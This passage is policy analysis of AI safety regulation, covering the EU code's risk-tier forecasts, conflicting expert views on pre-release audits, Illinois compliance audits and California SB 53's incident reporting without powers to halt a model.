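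The code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. If the AI Office kept and scored these forecasts, it would learn within a few years which companies understand their own progress. That would help the office decide whose safety margins to trust, though it wouldn't show who is right about extinction.

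Experts disagree about how useful audits are. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before release would reduce it. In RAND's study a few months later, experts rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. The experts in the first study were judging audits in which outsiders test the model itself. Neither study measured how much risk an audit removes. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. These audits can still reveal that a company has broken its promises, which a regulator would otherwise have to trust it to keep.

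Evidence is useful only if someone can act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. If the reports showed a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, California would have to pass another law or persuade a court to intervene. Legislators could avoid the delay by deciding now which findings would trigger stricter duties, as Bommasani and colleagues proposed in their blueprint.
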